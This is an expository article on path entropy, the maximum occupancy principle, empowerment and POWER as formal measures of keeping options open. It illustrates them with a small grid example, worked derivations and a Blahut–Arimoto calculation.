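# Path entropy, empowerment and average optimal value as measures of keeping options open

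## The question and the tools: states, paths, entropy and channel capacity

Keeping options open means staying in a position from which many different futures remain possible. A person who saves money with no purchase in mind does this, as does an Othello player who prefers positions with many available moves. Researchers in physics, neuroscience, robotics and machine learning have tried to measure it. Such a measure lets us compare two situations, or build a machine that chooses between them, without first specifying the machine's goal. Three proposed measures are path entropy, empowerment and average optimal value, each based on a different idea of what an option is.

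Suppose a visitor must choose between two rooms. The left room has six working doors, each opening onto a different garden. The right room has six buttons that aren't wired to anything and a machine that sends the visitor to one of the same six gardens at random. Both rooms can lead to all six gardens, but the visitor can choose among them only in the left room. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2022) simulates a room much like the right-hand one, where agents jump to a random neighbouring square whatever action they take. One point on which the measures differ is whether such a room is rich in options. Stating this difference exactly requires some terms from the theory of decision processes and from information theory.

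### A grid with a pit

Our example is a three-by-three grid of squares with a pit in the north-east corner. An agent (anything that acts, such as an animal, a robot or a program) occupies one square at a time, and that square is its *state*. It has five *actions*: step north, east, south or west, or stay put. If it steps into a wall, it stays where it is. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes an agent with the same five actions in a ten-by-ten maze.

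The *transition probability* $p(s'|s,a)$ is the chance that state $s'$ comes next if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. On a dry floor, stepping east from the centre leads to the east square with probability 1. On a wet floor, that probability might be 0.8, with a 0.2 chance that the agent slips and stays where it is. These probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there, which makes the grid a *Markov decision process*. The state must therefore include everything that affects what happens next, which is often more than location. In the five-by-five grid of *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026), the agent also has an energy reserve that drops by one at each step unless the agent lands on food, so being on the same square with a different reserve is a different state.

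A *policy*, written $\pi(a|s)$, is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for each state. "Always go north" is a policy, and so is "pick one of the five moves at random". A *path* is a sequence of states, such as centre, south, south-west, with or without the actions taken. The pit is an *absorbing state*, one that the agent cannot leave. Death is an absorbing state in many of the simulations, and so is running out of energy in Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid.

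Any measure of open options also needs a rule for how far ahead to look. The rule can be a fixed *horizon*, which counts only what can happen within $n$ steps, or a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which gives each step $\gamma$ times the weight of the step before it. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights are 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, and add up to 10. With $\gamma = 0.5$, they add up to 2.

Discounting matters most when there are rewards to collect. A *reward function* assigns a number to each state, and the *optimal value* of a state is the largest expected discounted sum of rewards that any policy can achieve from there. Suppose the north-west corner of the dry grid gives a reward of 1 per step and every other square gives 0. At $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent already in that corner can stay there and collect a total of 10. An agent at the centre needs two steps to reach the corner, so it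 collects $0.81 + 0.729 + \dots = 8.1$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the optimal value is 2 in the corner and 0.5 at the centre, which is three quarters lower. The optimal value of the pit is 0 at any discount.

### Entropy, and what one variable tells about another

*Entropy* measures uncertainty about an outcome before anyone observes it. For a random variable $X$ with probabilities $p(x)$,

$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x).$$

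Entropy is in *bits* if the logarithm is to base 2 and in *nats* if it is natural, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a fair die has $\log_2 6 \approx 2.585$ bits. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only 0.469 bits, because one can usually guess the result. Entropy is zero when the outcome is certain, and for a given number of outcomes it is largest when all are equally likely.

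*Conditional entropy* is the uncertainty about one variable that remains, on average, once another is known:

$$H(Y|X) = \sum_x p(x)\,H(Y|X=x).$$

If someone rolls a fair die and tells us only whether the number is odd or even, three faces remain possible, so the conditional entropy is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits.

Conditional entropy can also be used to compute the entropy of a whole path. The entropy of two variables taken together is $H(X_1) + H(X_2|X_1)$. The entropy of a longer sequence is the sum of the uncertainty about each step given the steps before it. Three tosses of a fair coin have eight possible sequences and an entropy of 3 bits, one for each toss.

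*Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other:

$$I(X;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y|X).$$

In the die example, the mutual information is $2.585 - 1.585 = 1$ bit, the information in one yes-or-no answer. The formula also distinguishes the two rooms. Suppose the visitor rolls a die to pick a door in the left room or a button in the right room. Let $X$ be that choice and $Y$ the garden where the visitor ends up. In both rooms, $H(Y)$ is 2.585 bits. In the left room, the door determines the garden, so $H(Y|X)$ is zero and the mutual information is 2.585 bits. In the right room, the button has no effect on the garden, so $H(Y|X)$ equals $H(Y)$ and the mutual information is zero.

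Mutual information depends on how the visitor behaves, though. A visitor who always takes the same door produces none, even in the left room, and yet the other five doors still work. *Channel capacity* removes this dependence. A *channel* is a fixed set of probabilities $p(y|x)$ linking inputs to outputs, and its capacity is the largest mutual information that any choice of input distribution can achieve:

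$$C = \max_{p(x)} I(X;Y).$$

Suppose one person lays a coin on a table, choosing heads or tails, and a waiter accidentally turns it over one time in ten before a second person looks. If the first person chooses heads and tails equally often, the mutual information is $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits. No other mix of heads and tails gives more, so this is the capacity. Someone who always lays the coin heads up transmits nothing, but the capacity is still 0.531 bits because the waiter still turns the coin over one time in ten. If the waiter turned it over half the time, the capacity would be zero.

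The best input distribution is not always uniform. In the south-west corner of the dry grid, three of the five actions (south, west and stay) leave the agent where it is, and the other two lead to the squares north and east. If the agent picks all five actions equally often, the next square has probabilities 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5 and an entropy of 1.371 bits. Choosing the actions so that the three squares come up equally often raises the entropy to $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits, which is the capacity. For noisy channels without a convenient symmetry, the iterative Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the maximum numerically.

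### The three measures and their proponents

Path entropy is the entropy of the probability distribution over possible paths from a given state. In *Causal Entropic Forces* (2013), Wissner-Gross and Freer proposed it as the basis of a physical model of adaptive behaviour. Rubén Moreno-Bote's group in Barcelona later developed a related idea, the *maximum occupancy principle*, in which agents maximise the discounted entropy of their future actions and states.

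Empowerment is the channel capacity from an agent's next $n$ actions to the state or sensor reading that follows. *Empowerment* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) introduced it as a measure of control that would apply equally to a bacterium near sugar and a person with money in the bank.

Average optimal value is the optimal value of a state averaged over many possible reward functions, and POWER is a rescaled version that leaves out the reward of the starting state. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) defined POWER in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* to work out when agents with very different goals would all have reason to keep their options open.

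### Scoring a state and climbing the score

Each of these definitions yields a number for a state. A number does not move anything; for that one has to add a rule that turns scores into actions. The literature often passes from one to the other within a line or two. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, for instance, introduce empowerment as an objective that encourages certain actions, and in the next sentence as a quantity of mutual information. (Their experiments do keep the steps apart: they compute each objective, derive a policy from it, and only then simulate what the agent does.)

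The grid shows that an agent can have the most options available and never use them. Looking one step ahead on the dry floor, the capacity from action to next square is $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits at the centre, 2 bits on the squares along the edges, 1.585 bits in the three safe corners and zero in the pit. If the agent follows the simplest rule, taking at each step the action that leads to the square with the highest capacity, it walks to the centre and stays there.

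There are many other rules. Wissner-Gross and Freer turn path entropy into a force that pushes a system in the direction in which the entropy rises fastest, and a separate parameter sets the strength of the force. *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018) describes an agent that picks a whole sequence of actions to maximise its empowerment at the end of the sequence, so it can plan over one number of steps and calculate empowerment over another. An agent could also add up the scores of all the states it passes through. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, warn that this can change how a policy scores, and they confine their own comparisons to one fixed state. An agent's score can also be raised without moving it. Klyubin and his co-authors kept their agent's location fixed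 and let simulated evolution redesign its sensors and actuators.

*Keep Your Options Open* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2008) provides the clearest experimental case. A controller pushes a cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons at each step, and a pole is hinged on the cart. The paper scores starting conditions by the capacity of the channel from ten successive pushes (1,024 possible sequences) to the pole's final angle, sorted into 101 bins. Among poles that start at rest, the upright one scores highest. If the pole can also start in motion, one that leans to one side while swinging back towards the vertical scores up to 0.07 bits more. An experimenter can set the pole up that way by hand, but the controller cannot bring it into that condition in a sustained run. When the controller chose the push with the higher-scoring result at every step, it balanced the pole upright. A forecast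 based only on a map of the scores would therefore have been wrong about where the agent ends up. The controller's success also isn't evidence for the score alone, because it depended partly on the greedy rule and the mechanics of the cart.

The definition of empowerment also contains a distribution over actions, the one that attains the maximum, which is easily mistaken for a description of what the agent does. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, state that it differs from the distribution that governs an empowerment-driven agent's actions, and Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call it a device for scoring the state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calls it the "probing policy". In the south-west corner of the grid, the probing policy keeps the agent in place a third of the time,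 whereas an agent that moves to states with higher empowerment leaves the corner at once.

In the maximum occupancy principle, by contrast, the score of a state depends on the policy the agent actually follows, because the entropy of the agent's own action choices is part of what it maximises. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues solve a single set of equations for both the best attainable score and the policy that attains it, so the agent does not score states first and then choose its actions in a separate step.

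An agent may seek POWER itself, or it may maximise a particular reward function and may or may not pass through high-POWER states on the way. Most of Turner and colleagues' theorems about behaviour concern the second kind of agent. They prove that under certain symmetries of the environment, actions that lead to higher POWER are also optimal for most reward functions. But they also construct an environment in which seeking POWER is a detour for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER averages over reward functions, so a route that yields very high reward under a minority of them can raise the average even though a different route is better under most of them.

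## Path entropy: measuring the variety of futures that may unfold

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have far more crumpled arrangements than straight ones, and random thermal motion keeps carrying them towards the crumpled ones. Physicists call this kind of pull an *entropic force* and write it as $F = T\nabla S$, where $T$ is the temperature and $\nabla S$ is the gradient of the entropy, which points in the direction of fastest increase. Wissner-Gross and Freer kept the formula but used the entropy of the paths that a system could follow from now on, rather than of the arrangements it could have now.

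The main argument for such a force is that it doesn't refer to any goal. If one rule makes very different systems behave as if they had purposes, perhaps nobody needs to specify those purposes. Wissner-Gross and Freer argue that an agent that keeps diverse paths open would also be ready for any changes in its surroundings, which could help it survive. They compare such agents to organisms competing for resources, with future histories in place of material resources.

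### Causal path entropy and its force

The *causal path entropy* of a present state $X$ with horizon $\tau$ is

$$S_c(X,\tau) = -k_B\int \Pr(x(t)|x(0))\,\ln \Pr(x(t)|x(0))\,\mathcal{D}x(t).$$

This is Shannon entropy applied to whole paths $x(t)$ that start at $x(0)$ and last for a time $\tau$. Positions vary continuously, so an integral over paths replaces the sum. The factor $k_B$, Boltzmann's constant, converts nats into physical units. The probability of each path averages over everything the surroundings might do during that time. "Causal" means that every path in the integral begins at the present state.

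The dry grid with the pit gives a discrete version. Suppose the agent picks each of its five moves equally often. The middle squares of the north and south sides both have a path entropy of 1.92 bits over one step, but over two steps the south square has 3.70 bits and the north square only 3.43. The difference arises because the north square borders the pit, and an agent that falls in has only one possible path from then on. This lowers the path entropy only when the horizon extends beyond the step on which the agent falls.

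The *causal entropic force* is

$$F(X_0,\tau) = T_c\,\nabla_X S_c(X,\tau)\big|_{X_0}.$$

The force has two free parameters. The *causal path temperature* $T_c$ sets how hard it pushes towards states with more diverse futures, and $\tau$ sets how far ahead those futures extend. Both must be large enough to produce nontrivial behaviour. In the simulations below, Wissner-Gross and Freer saw such behaviour when $k_BT_c$ exceeded the typical energy of the system's own motion and $\tau$ exceeded that motion's typical timescale. For a pole hinged on a cart, the energy is the amount needed to lift the hanging pole, and the timescale is the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle under gravity.

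The force vanishes in three limits:

- The dynamics are the same at every position. A particle in endless empty space may have very diverse futures, but moving a little to the left doesn't make them any more diverse. Wissner-Gross and Freer therefore confine their systems to a bounded region.
- The horizon $\tau$ shrinks to zero, which leaves the paths no time to diverge.
- The system and its environment are both deterministic. Each state then has exactly one future, and the entropy is zero everywhere.

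Causal path entropy is zero when there is no source of randomness, even if the agent has many options. For example, an agent on the dry grid that always steps north has a path entropy of zero at the centre, although five different moves are available there.

Wissner-Gross and Freer supply the randomness with a heat bath at temperature $T_r$, which gives random kicks at short, regular intervals to the parts of the system that the force acts on. They then derive a formula for the force on each of those parts:

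$$F_j(X_0,\tau) = -\frac{2T_c}{T_r}\int f_j(0)\,\Pr(x(t)|x(0))\,\ln\Pr(x(t)|x(0))\,\mathcal{D}x(t).$$

Here $f_j(0)$ is the first random kick. If we simulated many futures from the present state, each would begin with a kick to the left or right, with equal probability. The formula averages these first kicks, giving more weight to a kick if the path that follows is individually improbable, as paths are when there are many alternatives. A plain average would be zero, but if left kicks lead to more varied futures, the weighted average points left, and the force pushes the system that way. The variety of futures includes the motion of every part of the system, even parts that the force doesn't act on.

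### Four simulations

In the simplest of the four simulations, the force acts on both directions of a particle's motion in a two-dimensional box and pushes the particle to the centre. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that the centre is the position farthest from the walls, so a randomly moving particle has the most diverse paths from there. Under diffusion alone, the particle's average position would drift towards the centre, but its most likely position would stay where it started.

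In the second simulation, a pole hangs from a cart, and the force acts only on the cart. The cart swung the pole up and kept it balanced with small irregular movements, which the researchers compared to the way people sway when standing. They explain that swinging an upright pole to any other angle takes less energy than lifting a hanging one. A pole that kept spinning would also pass through every angle, but always in the same direction, which would limit the variety of its angular momenta.

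The other two simulations imitate tests that researchers have given to chimpanzees, crows, rooks and elephants. In the tool-use puzzle, a large disc represents the animal. One small disc is stuck inside a tube too narrow for the large disc to enter, and another lies outside. The force drove the large disc to knock the outer small disc into the tube, where it hit and released the stuck one. The large disc could then push the released disc around directly. Because the entropy covers the motion of every disc, freeing a stuck one adds to the variety of the large disc's futures.

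The cooperation puzzle has two discs in separate compartments, each under an independent force. Each disc can push on a handle, and a string connects the two handles. If the discs push down together, the string pulls a target object to where both can reach it. Wissner-Gross and Freer chose the masses and drag so that pushing together worked much better than pushing alone, and they placed the discs unevenly so that the discs had to coordinate their timing. The discs first lined up and then pushed down together. Once the object was within reach, they knocked it about. Wissner-Gross and Freer again explain this behavior by arguing that an accessible object gives both discs more diverse paths.

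Wissner-Gross and Freer believed that these were the first times a simple physical process had completed such animal cognition tests. They suggested that causal entropic forces might be a general, and potentially universal, model of adaptive behaviour. In *A new equation for intelligence*, a talk for a general audience, Wissner-Gross (2013) went further and presented the formula as an equation for intelligence. Wissner-Gross said that tool use, upright walking and cooperation all follow from maximising "future freedom of action".

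The simulations show one rule producing four kinds of behaviour without a task-specific reward, which counts in its favour. They are weaker evidence about intelligence in general. The experimenters chose which parts to apply the force to and built puzzles in which the behaviour they were looking for led to a greater variety of futures. They also offer their explanations as heuristics rather than calculations. Kappen (2013), in *Comment*, argues that noise of equal strength everywhere produces no force, which would leave at least the box and the pole unexplained.

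One can use the measure without accepting the claim about intelligence. *Resilience as pathway diversity* (2019) calls that claim controversial and uses causal entropy only to describe how many pathways remain open to people, with a simple model of a poverty trap as its example. In *The entropic basis of collective behaviour*, Mann and Garnett (2014) interpret the principle as a statement of ignorance. An observer who knows nothing about an agent's long-term plans should treat all of its available future paths as equally likely, which makes the probability of each immediate choice proportional to the number of paths that follow it.

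This assumption can make the members of a group stick together. Mann and Garnett imagine eight agents choosing between two doors. One door leads to four further options and the other to just one, but the agents don't know which is which. If they chose independently and at random, all eight would pick the same door less than 1% of the time. Under Mann and Garnett's formula, they do so about 17% of the time, because most of the paths lie behind the door with four options, whichever door that is.

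Mann and Garnett also depart from the 2013 definition by setting the probabilities of paths equal, whereas Wissner-Gross and Freer take them from the system's physics. Equal probabilities give the highest entropy that a given set of paths can have. An agent that could choose its behaviour to maximise path entropy would therefore try to make its possible futures equally likely.

### The maximum occupancy principle

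The maximum occupancy principle is a theory of such an agent. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that most theories of behaviour assume that agents maximise some reward, but it's often unclear what the reward should be. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, could maximise the weight of the dust it collects, the volume, or its energy efficiency, and few people would accept money or food as the sole goal of a living being. They propose instead that agents seek food and safety so that they can keep moving and acting in varied ways, rather than acting in order to obtain rewards.

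To make this precise, they ask how much an agent gains by "occupying" a particular next step, meaning an action together with the state that follows it. They write the gain as $C(p)$ and impose four conditions:

1. The gain depends only on the probability $p$ of the step.
2. Less probable steps bring a larger gain.
3. The gain changes smoothly with $p$.
4. Gains add up over time: the expected gain from a two-step path equals the expected gain from its first step plus the expected gain from its second.

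The only functions that meet all four conditions are $C(p) = -k\ln p$ with $k>0$. The proof starts with a path on which every step is certain, where condition 4 gives $C(1) = C(1) + C(1)$, so a certain step brings no gain. If a step with probability $t$ instead leads to a state with $n$ equally likely successors, condition 4 gives $C(t/n) = C(t) + C(1/n)$. The function must therefore turn multiplication into addition, and any smooth, decreasing function that does this is a negative logarithm. The average of $-\ln p$ over all possible steps is their entropy.

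The theorem shows that anyone who accepts all four conditions must use entropy, but the conditions can be disputed. Condition 1 ignores how different the outcomes are from one another, so two nearly identical gardens count for as much as a garden and a desert. Condition 4 rules out diminishing returns, so someone who thinks a tenth varied day adds less than the first would reject it.

### Two weights and a value for every state

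The probability of a step is the probability of the action times the probability of the resulting state, so its logarithm splits into two parts. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues give each part its own weight, $\alpha > 0$ for actions and $\beta \ge 0$ for state transitions, and discount the future by $\gamma$. The weighted entropy of step $t$ is then

$$g_t = \alpha H(A|s_t) + \beta H(S'|s_t,a_t),$$

and the value of a state under a policy $\pi$ is the expected discounted total of these entropies:

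$$V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[g_0 + \gamma g_1 + \gamma^2 g_2 + \dots\,\big|\,s_0 = s\big].$$

$H(A|s_t)$ is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, and $H(S'|s_t,a_t)$ is the uncertainty about the next state that remains after that choice. On the dry grid, the second term is always zero. On the wet floor, a step east from the centre fails one time in five, so the second term is 0.50 nats for that step.

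The theorem applies to the unsplit probability, which means equal weights. Unequal weights are a further modelling choice. Unless otherwise stated, the experiments use $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, which counts only the variety of the agent's actions. Much of the reported behaviour therefore comes from a special case that doesn't follow from the theorem.

Because the gains add up, the value of a state equals the entropy of the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads. An equation of this form, which relates the value of each state to the values of its successors, is a *Bellman equation*. For the best possible policy, let

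$$Q(s,a) = \beta H(S'|s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,V^*(s')$$

be what action $a$ contributes apart from the entropy of choosing it. The optimal value and the optimal policy are then

$$V^*(s) = \alpha\ln\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}, \qquad \pi^*(a|s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'}e^{Q(s,a')/\alpha}}.$$

The policy is a *softmax*, which gives every available action some chance of being chosen, with exponentially higher chances for actions with a higher $Q$. Multiplying both weights by the same number rescales the values but leaves the policy unchanged, so only the ratio $\beta/\alpha$ affects behaviour.

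Suppose that a single agent faces Mann and Garnett's two doors and knows which has four options behind it and which has one. Suppose also that there is nothing left to choose afterwards, and that $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. Without discounting, the states behind the doors have values of $\ln 4$ and $\ln 1 = 0$. The softmax gives the doors weights of 4 and 1, so the agent takes the door with four options 80% of the time. Each of the five complete paths then has a probability of 1/5, as Mann and Garnett assumed. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent takes the door with four options 78% of the time.

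The weight $\beta$ matters when outcomes are uncertain. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) describes an agent that makes a single choice between two actions. One action has a certain result, and the other leads to one of two states at random. With $\beta = 0$, the agent chooses each action half the time. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$, it takes the random action two-thirds of the time, which makes all three combinations of action and result equally likely. In larger worlds, the same weight can lead an agent into a room where its actions have no predictable effect.

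The equation for $V^*$ has the unknown values on both sides, but it can be solved by simple iteration. Every state starts with a value of zero, and each round puts the current values into the right-hand side to get new ones. Entropy is never negative, so the values never fall between rounds, and discounting keeps them below a fixed ceiling, so they converge. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that the iteration reaches the same solution whether the starting values are positive or negative, and that no policy can achieve a higher value in any state.

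### Why death scores zero

An absorbing state has only one available action, "stay", and one possible result. Both entropies remain zero, so the state's value is zero, which is the lowest possible value because neither weight is negative. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues say that their theory thus contains an implicit survival instinct, even though the agent is given no explicit penalty for dying.

The strength of this preference for survival depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Suppose an agent must either fall into a pit or enter a room where it will always have two actions to choose from. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, the room is worth $\ln 2/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the odds in favour of the room are 512 to 1. At $\gamma = 0.5$, they are only 2 to 1, so the agent chooses the pit a third of the time. The result also depends on how the designer models death. If a dead agent still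 had several ineffective actions to choose from, it would continue to accumulate action entropy forever.

In one simulation, a more far-sighted agent ($\gamma = 0.98$), a "mouse", lived in a small grid with a home, a single food source and a "cat" that tended to chase it. The mouse maximised only the entropy of its own actions. It often lured the cat around an obstacle and then ran to the unguarded food. It fled from the cat when its energy was high but risked capture to eat when its energy was low. It circled the obstacle clockwise and anticlockwise about equally often. A comparison agent, rewarded for each step it stayed alive and given enough random actions to match the mouse's lifespan, went clockwise in up to 90% of its circuits.

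Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues base their main argument from biology on this lasting variety. In a known environment, a reward maximiser always has an optimal policy without randomness, so its behaviour should become fixed once it has learned enough, while a maximum occupancy agent's behaviour stays variable. They point out that well-trained mice still make occasional random choices in simple two-option tasks, and that adult male birds sing more variably alone than when courting. These observations fit the theory, but they would also fit a reward-seeking animal that has imprecise control or keeps checking whether the world has changed.

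### Why a default policy spoils the measure

Many methods in machine learning use a close relative of action entropy. They penalise an agent for straying from a *default policy* $\pi_0$, and they measure the distance with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the default is to choose uniformly among the available actions, the agent's score at each step is

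$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = H(A|s) - \ln|\mathcal{A}(s)|,$$

where $|\mathcal{A}(s)|$ is the number of actions available in state $s$.

The subtracted term, the logarithm of the number of available actions, removes any credit for having more actions. In a state with nine actions, the highest possible entropy is $\ln 9$, and subtracting $\ln 9$ leaves a best score of zero. In an absorbing state with one action, the entropy and $\ln 1$ are both zero, so the best score is also zero. The divergence therefore measures only how evenly an agent uses the actions it has. With no other reward, the best policy is to act uniformly at random everywhere, and in the paper's grid such an agent soon died.

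One way around this is to give the default policy the same fixed list of actions in every state, including actions that are impossible there. The subtracted term then becomes a constant, and the preference for more actions returns. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues find it hard to justify a default policy that includes impossible actions.

### From physical trajectories to choices and chance

Causal path entropy measures the spread of a system's physical trajectories, whatever causes the spread. In the 2013 simulations, the heat bath randomly kicks only the parts that the force can push, so the kicks are a reasonable stand-in for an agent's possible actions. But the definition doesn't require this, and a system can also have high path entropy because its surroundings push it around at random. "Future freedom of action" is therefore a misleading description of the general measure.

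The maximum occupancy principle puts the agent's choices and the world's randomness in separate terms, so a modeller can decide how much weight to give each. The principle also works in a fully predictable world, where the causal entropic force is zero, because the agent can still vary its actions and values states that let it do so. But the modeller must now specify which events count as actions, which actions are available in each state, and the value of $\beta$.

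Mylonas and Moreno-Bote keep this separation when they extend the principle to agents that can't observe everything, such as whether a distant food source is full. They make the agent's beliefs part of its state, so the second entropy term covers unpredictable changes in belief as well as in the world. However, they too set $\beta$ to zero in their simulations.

In principle, $\beta$ could also be negative, though Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues don't pursue this case. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = -1$, an agent would be rewarded for varied actions and penalized for unpredictable results. The researchers note that this approximates empowerment, which measures only the variety that an agent's actions can reliably produce.

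## Empowerment: measuring the futures that actions can select

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even if they have no bottle to open. In their 2013 review, Salge and colleagues say they think this comes from a general preference for being prepared, rather than from comparing possible lives with and without a corkscrew. They offer empowerment as a way to measure preparedness.

The argument for such a preference comes from biology. An animal that touches a fire feels pain and pulls back, without working out how burns affect its chances of having offspring. Pain is a quick substitute for evolutionary fitness, but it covers only some dangers, and natural selection gives too little feedback to prepare an animal separately for every situation. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), suggest that a more general substitute could fill the gaps.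 They wanted a measure that an agent could calculate from its immediate surroundings and that took the same form for any body in any environment. Homeostasis doesn't meet this standard, because evolution has to determine which variables, such as temperature or blood sugar, each kind of organism keeps steady.

So they looked for what very different advantages have in common. Predators with better senses and limbs hunt better, high-ranking chimpanzees have a wider choice of mates, and people with money can do more things. They argue that the advantage in each case is greater influence over the future, of a kind the agent can perceive. Their rule for an agent with nothing more specific to do is "everything else being equal, keep your options open".

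Salge and colleagues state the biological hypothesis in a weak form, that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising empowerment, and say that existing work doesn't settle it. Empowerment also doesn't measure whether the available outcomes matter. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, warns that an empowerment-driven agent could get stuck flipping a switch with many settings, because the switch offers many predictable results.

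### What an agent could do

The *n-step empowerment* of a state $s$ is

$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} I(A_1,\dots,A_n;\,S_n\,|\,s).$$

Here $A_1,\dots,A_n$ are the agent's next $n$ actions, and $S_n$ is the state or sensor reading after the last action. The standard version assumes the agent chooses the whole sequence in advance, so each sequence is a single input to the channel.

Because empowerment is a maximum over the ways an agent could choose its actions, it measures the influence the agent could have, regardless of how it usually acts. In their 2008 paper, Klyubin and colleagues compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains.

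Empowerment sets actual behaviour aside for two reasons. First, it is meant to help an agent decide how to behave, so calculating it shouldn't require a finished policy. Second, an agent's actions can be correlated with its surroundings without influencing them. Belikov gives the example of an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. An observer can tell which room the agent is in from the way it turns, even though turning didn't put it there. Klyubin and colleagues avoid this problem by letting an independent random source pick the actions. If the later sensor reading then carries information about the actions, the actions must have affected it.

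### Counting destinations in a predictable world

In a deterministic world, each action sequence has one certain result, so $H(S_n|A_1,\dots,A_n)$ is zero and the mutual information is just the entropy of the final state. That entropy is highest when all reachable states are equally likely. The agent could achieve this by picking one sequence for each reachable state and using those sequences equally often. Empowerment is therefore the logarithm of the number of reachable end states:

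$$\mathcal{E}_n(s) = \log|\mathcal{R}_n(s)|.$$

On an endless dry floor with our usual five moves, an agent can reach $2n^2+2n+1$ squares in $n$ steps. At five steps, there are 3,125 action sequences but only 61 destinations. Different routes to the same square don't increase empowerment, so the five-step empowerment is $\log_2 61 \approx 5.93$ bits.

The small grid with the pit shows how empowerment differs from path entropy. Two-step path entropy was lower on the north square than on the south square because the north square borders the pit. Two-step empowerment is the same on both, $\log_2 7 \approx 2.81$ bits, because the agent can reach seven squares from each. Empowerment counts the pit as one more place the agent could go, since the agent could always go elsewhere instead.

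When actions can fail, empowerment is the logarithm of an *effective* number of destinations. If every move on the wet floor fails one time in five, one-step empowerment at the centre falls from 2.32 to 1.65 bits, which is equivalent to having about 3.1 perfectly reliable destinations.

### Why the agent isn't assumed to act at random

Assuming that the agent chooses all its actions equally often would simplify the calculation but could understate the agent's control, as Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) explain in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to one state and the last leads to another. Under uniform choice, the agent reaches the second state only once in a hundred tries on average, and the mutual information is just over 0.05 nats. Yet the agent can reliably produce either state, and the channel capacity reflects this.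 It equals $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ nats, which is the mutual information when the agent uses the odd action half the time.

The uniform calculation would also depend on how a designer lists the actions. Adding ninety-eight duplicate buttons would make the agent look almost powerless, even though it could still do everything it could before.

Traps have a similar effect over longer horizons. In another of Jung and colleagues' examples, an agent has two actions with distinct results, but most of the 32 possible five-step sequences end in an absorbing state. Under uniform choice, its effective number of options therefore falls from 2 at one step to 1.14 at five steps. At capacity, the number stays at 2, because the maximisation gives little weight to redundant ways of getting trapped.

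### The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm with two buttons

A small noisy example shows how the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm finds the best distribution over actions. Suppose a visitor faces two buttons. The reliable button always opens the left door, and the unreliable button opens the left or the right door with equal chance. The calculation goes as follows:

1. Start by giving each button a probability of 1/2.
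2. Work out how often each door opens overall. At first, the left door opens 3/4 of the time and the right door 1/4.
3. For each button $a$, calculate how much its own results differ from this overall pattern, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence $$d(a) = \sum_{s'}p(s'|a)\log_2\frac{p(s'|a)}{p(s')}.$$ For the reliable button, this is $\log_2\frac{4}{3} \approx 0.415$ bits. For the unreliable one, it is $\frac12\log_2\frac23 + \frac12\log_2 2 \approx 0.208$ bits.
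4. Multiply each button's probability by $2^{d(a)}$, which gives 0.667 and 0.577. Divide both by their sum to get the new probabilities, 0.536 and 0.464.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the mutual information hardly changes. At any point, the mutual information is the average of the two values of $d$, weighted by how often the visitor presses each button.

| Updates | Share of unreliable presses | $d$, reliable button (bits) | $d$, unreliable button (bits) | Mutual information (bits) |
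|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.415 | 0.208 | 0.311 |
| 1 | 0.464 | 0.381 | 0.244 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 0.441 | 0.359 | 0.271 | 0.320 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.345 | 0.289 | 0.321 |
| Limit | 0.400 | 0.322 | 0.322 | 0.322 |

The reliable button's results stand out more at first, so the first update increases its share. The left door then opens more often and becomes less informative, which brings the two values of $d$ closer. Once they are equal, no change in the mix would help.

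If the visitor presses the unreliable button a fraction $q$ of the time, the right door opens with probability $q/2$, and each unreliable press leaves one bit of uncertainty about which door opens. The mutual information between button and door is the entropy of a coin with bias $q/2$, minus $q$. It peaks at $q = 2/5$, where it equals $\log_2\frac54 \approx 0.322$ bits. A visitor who pressed only the unreliable button would maximize the door's entropy, at 1 bit, but would have no influence over which door opened.

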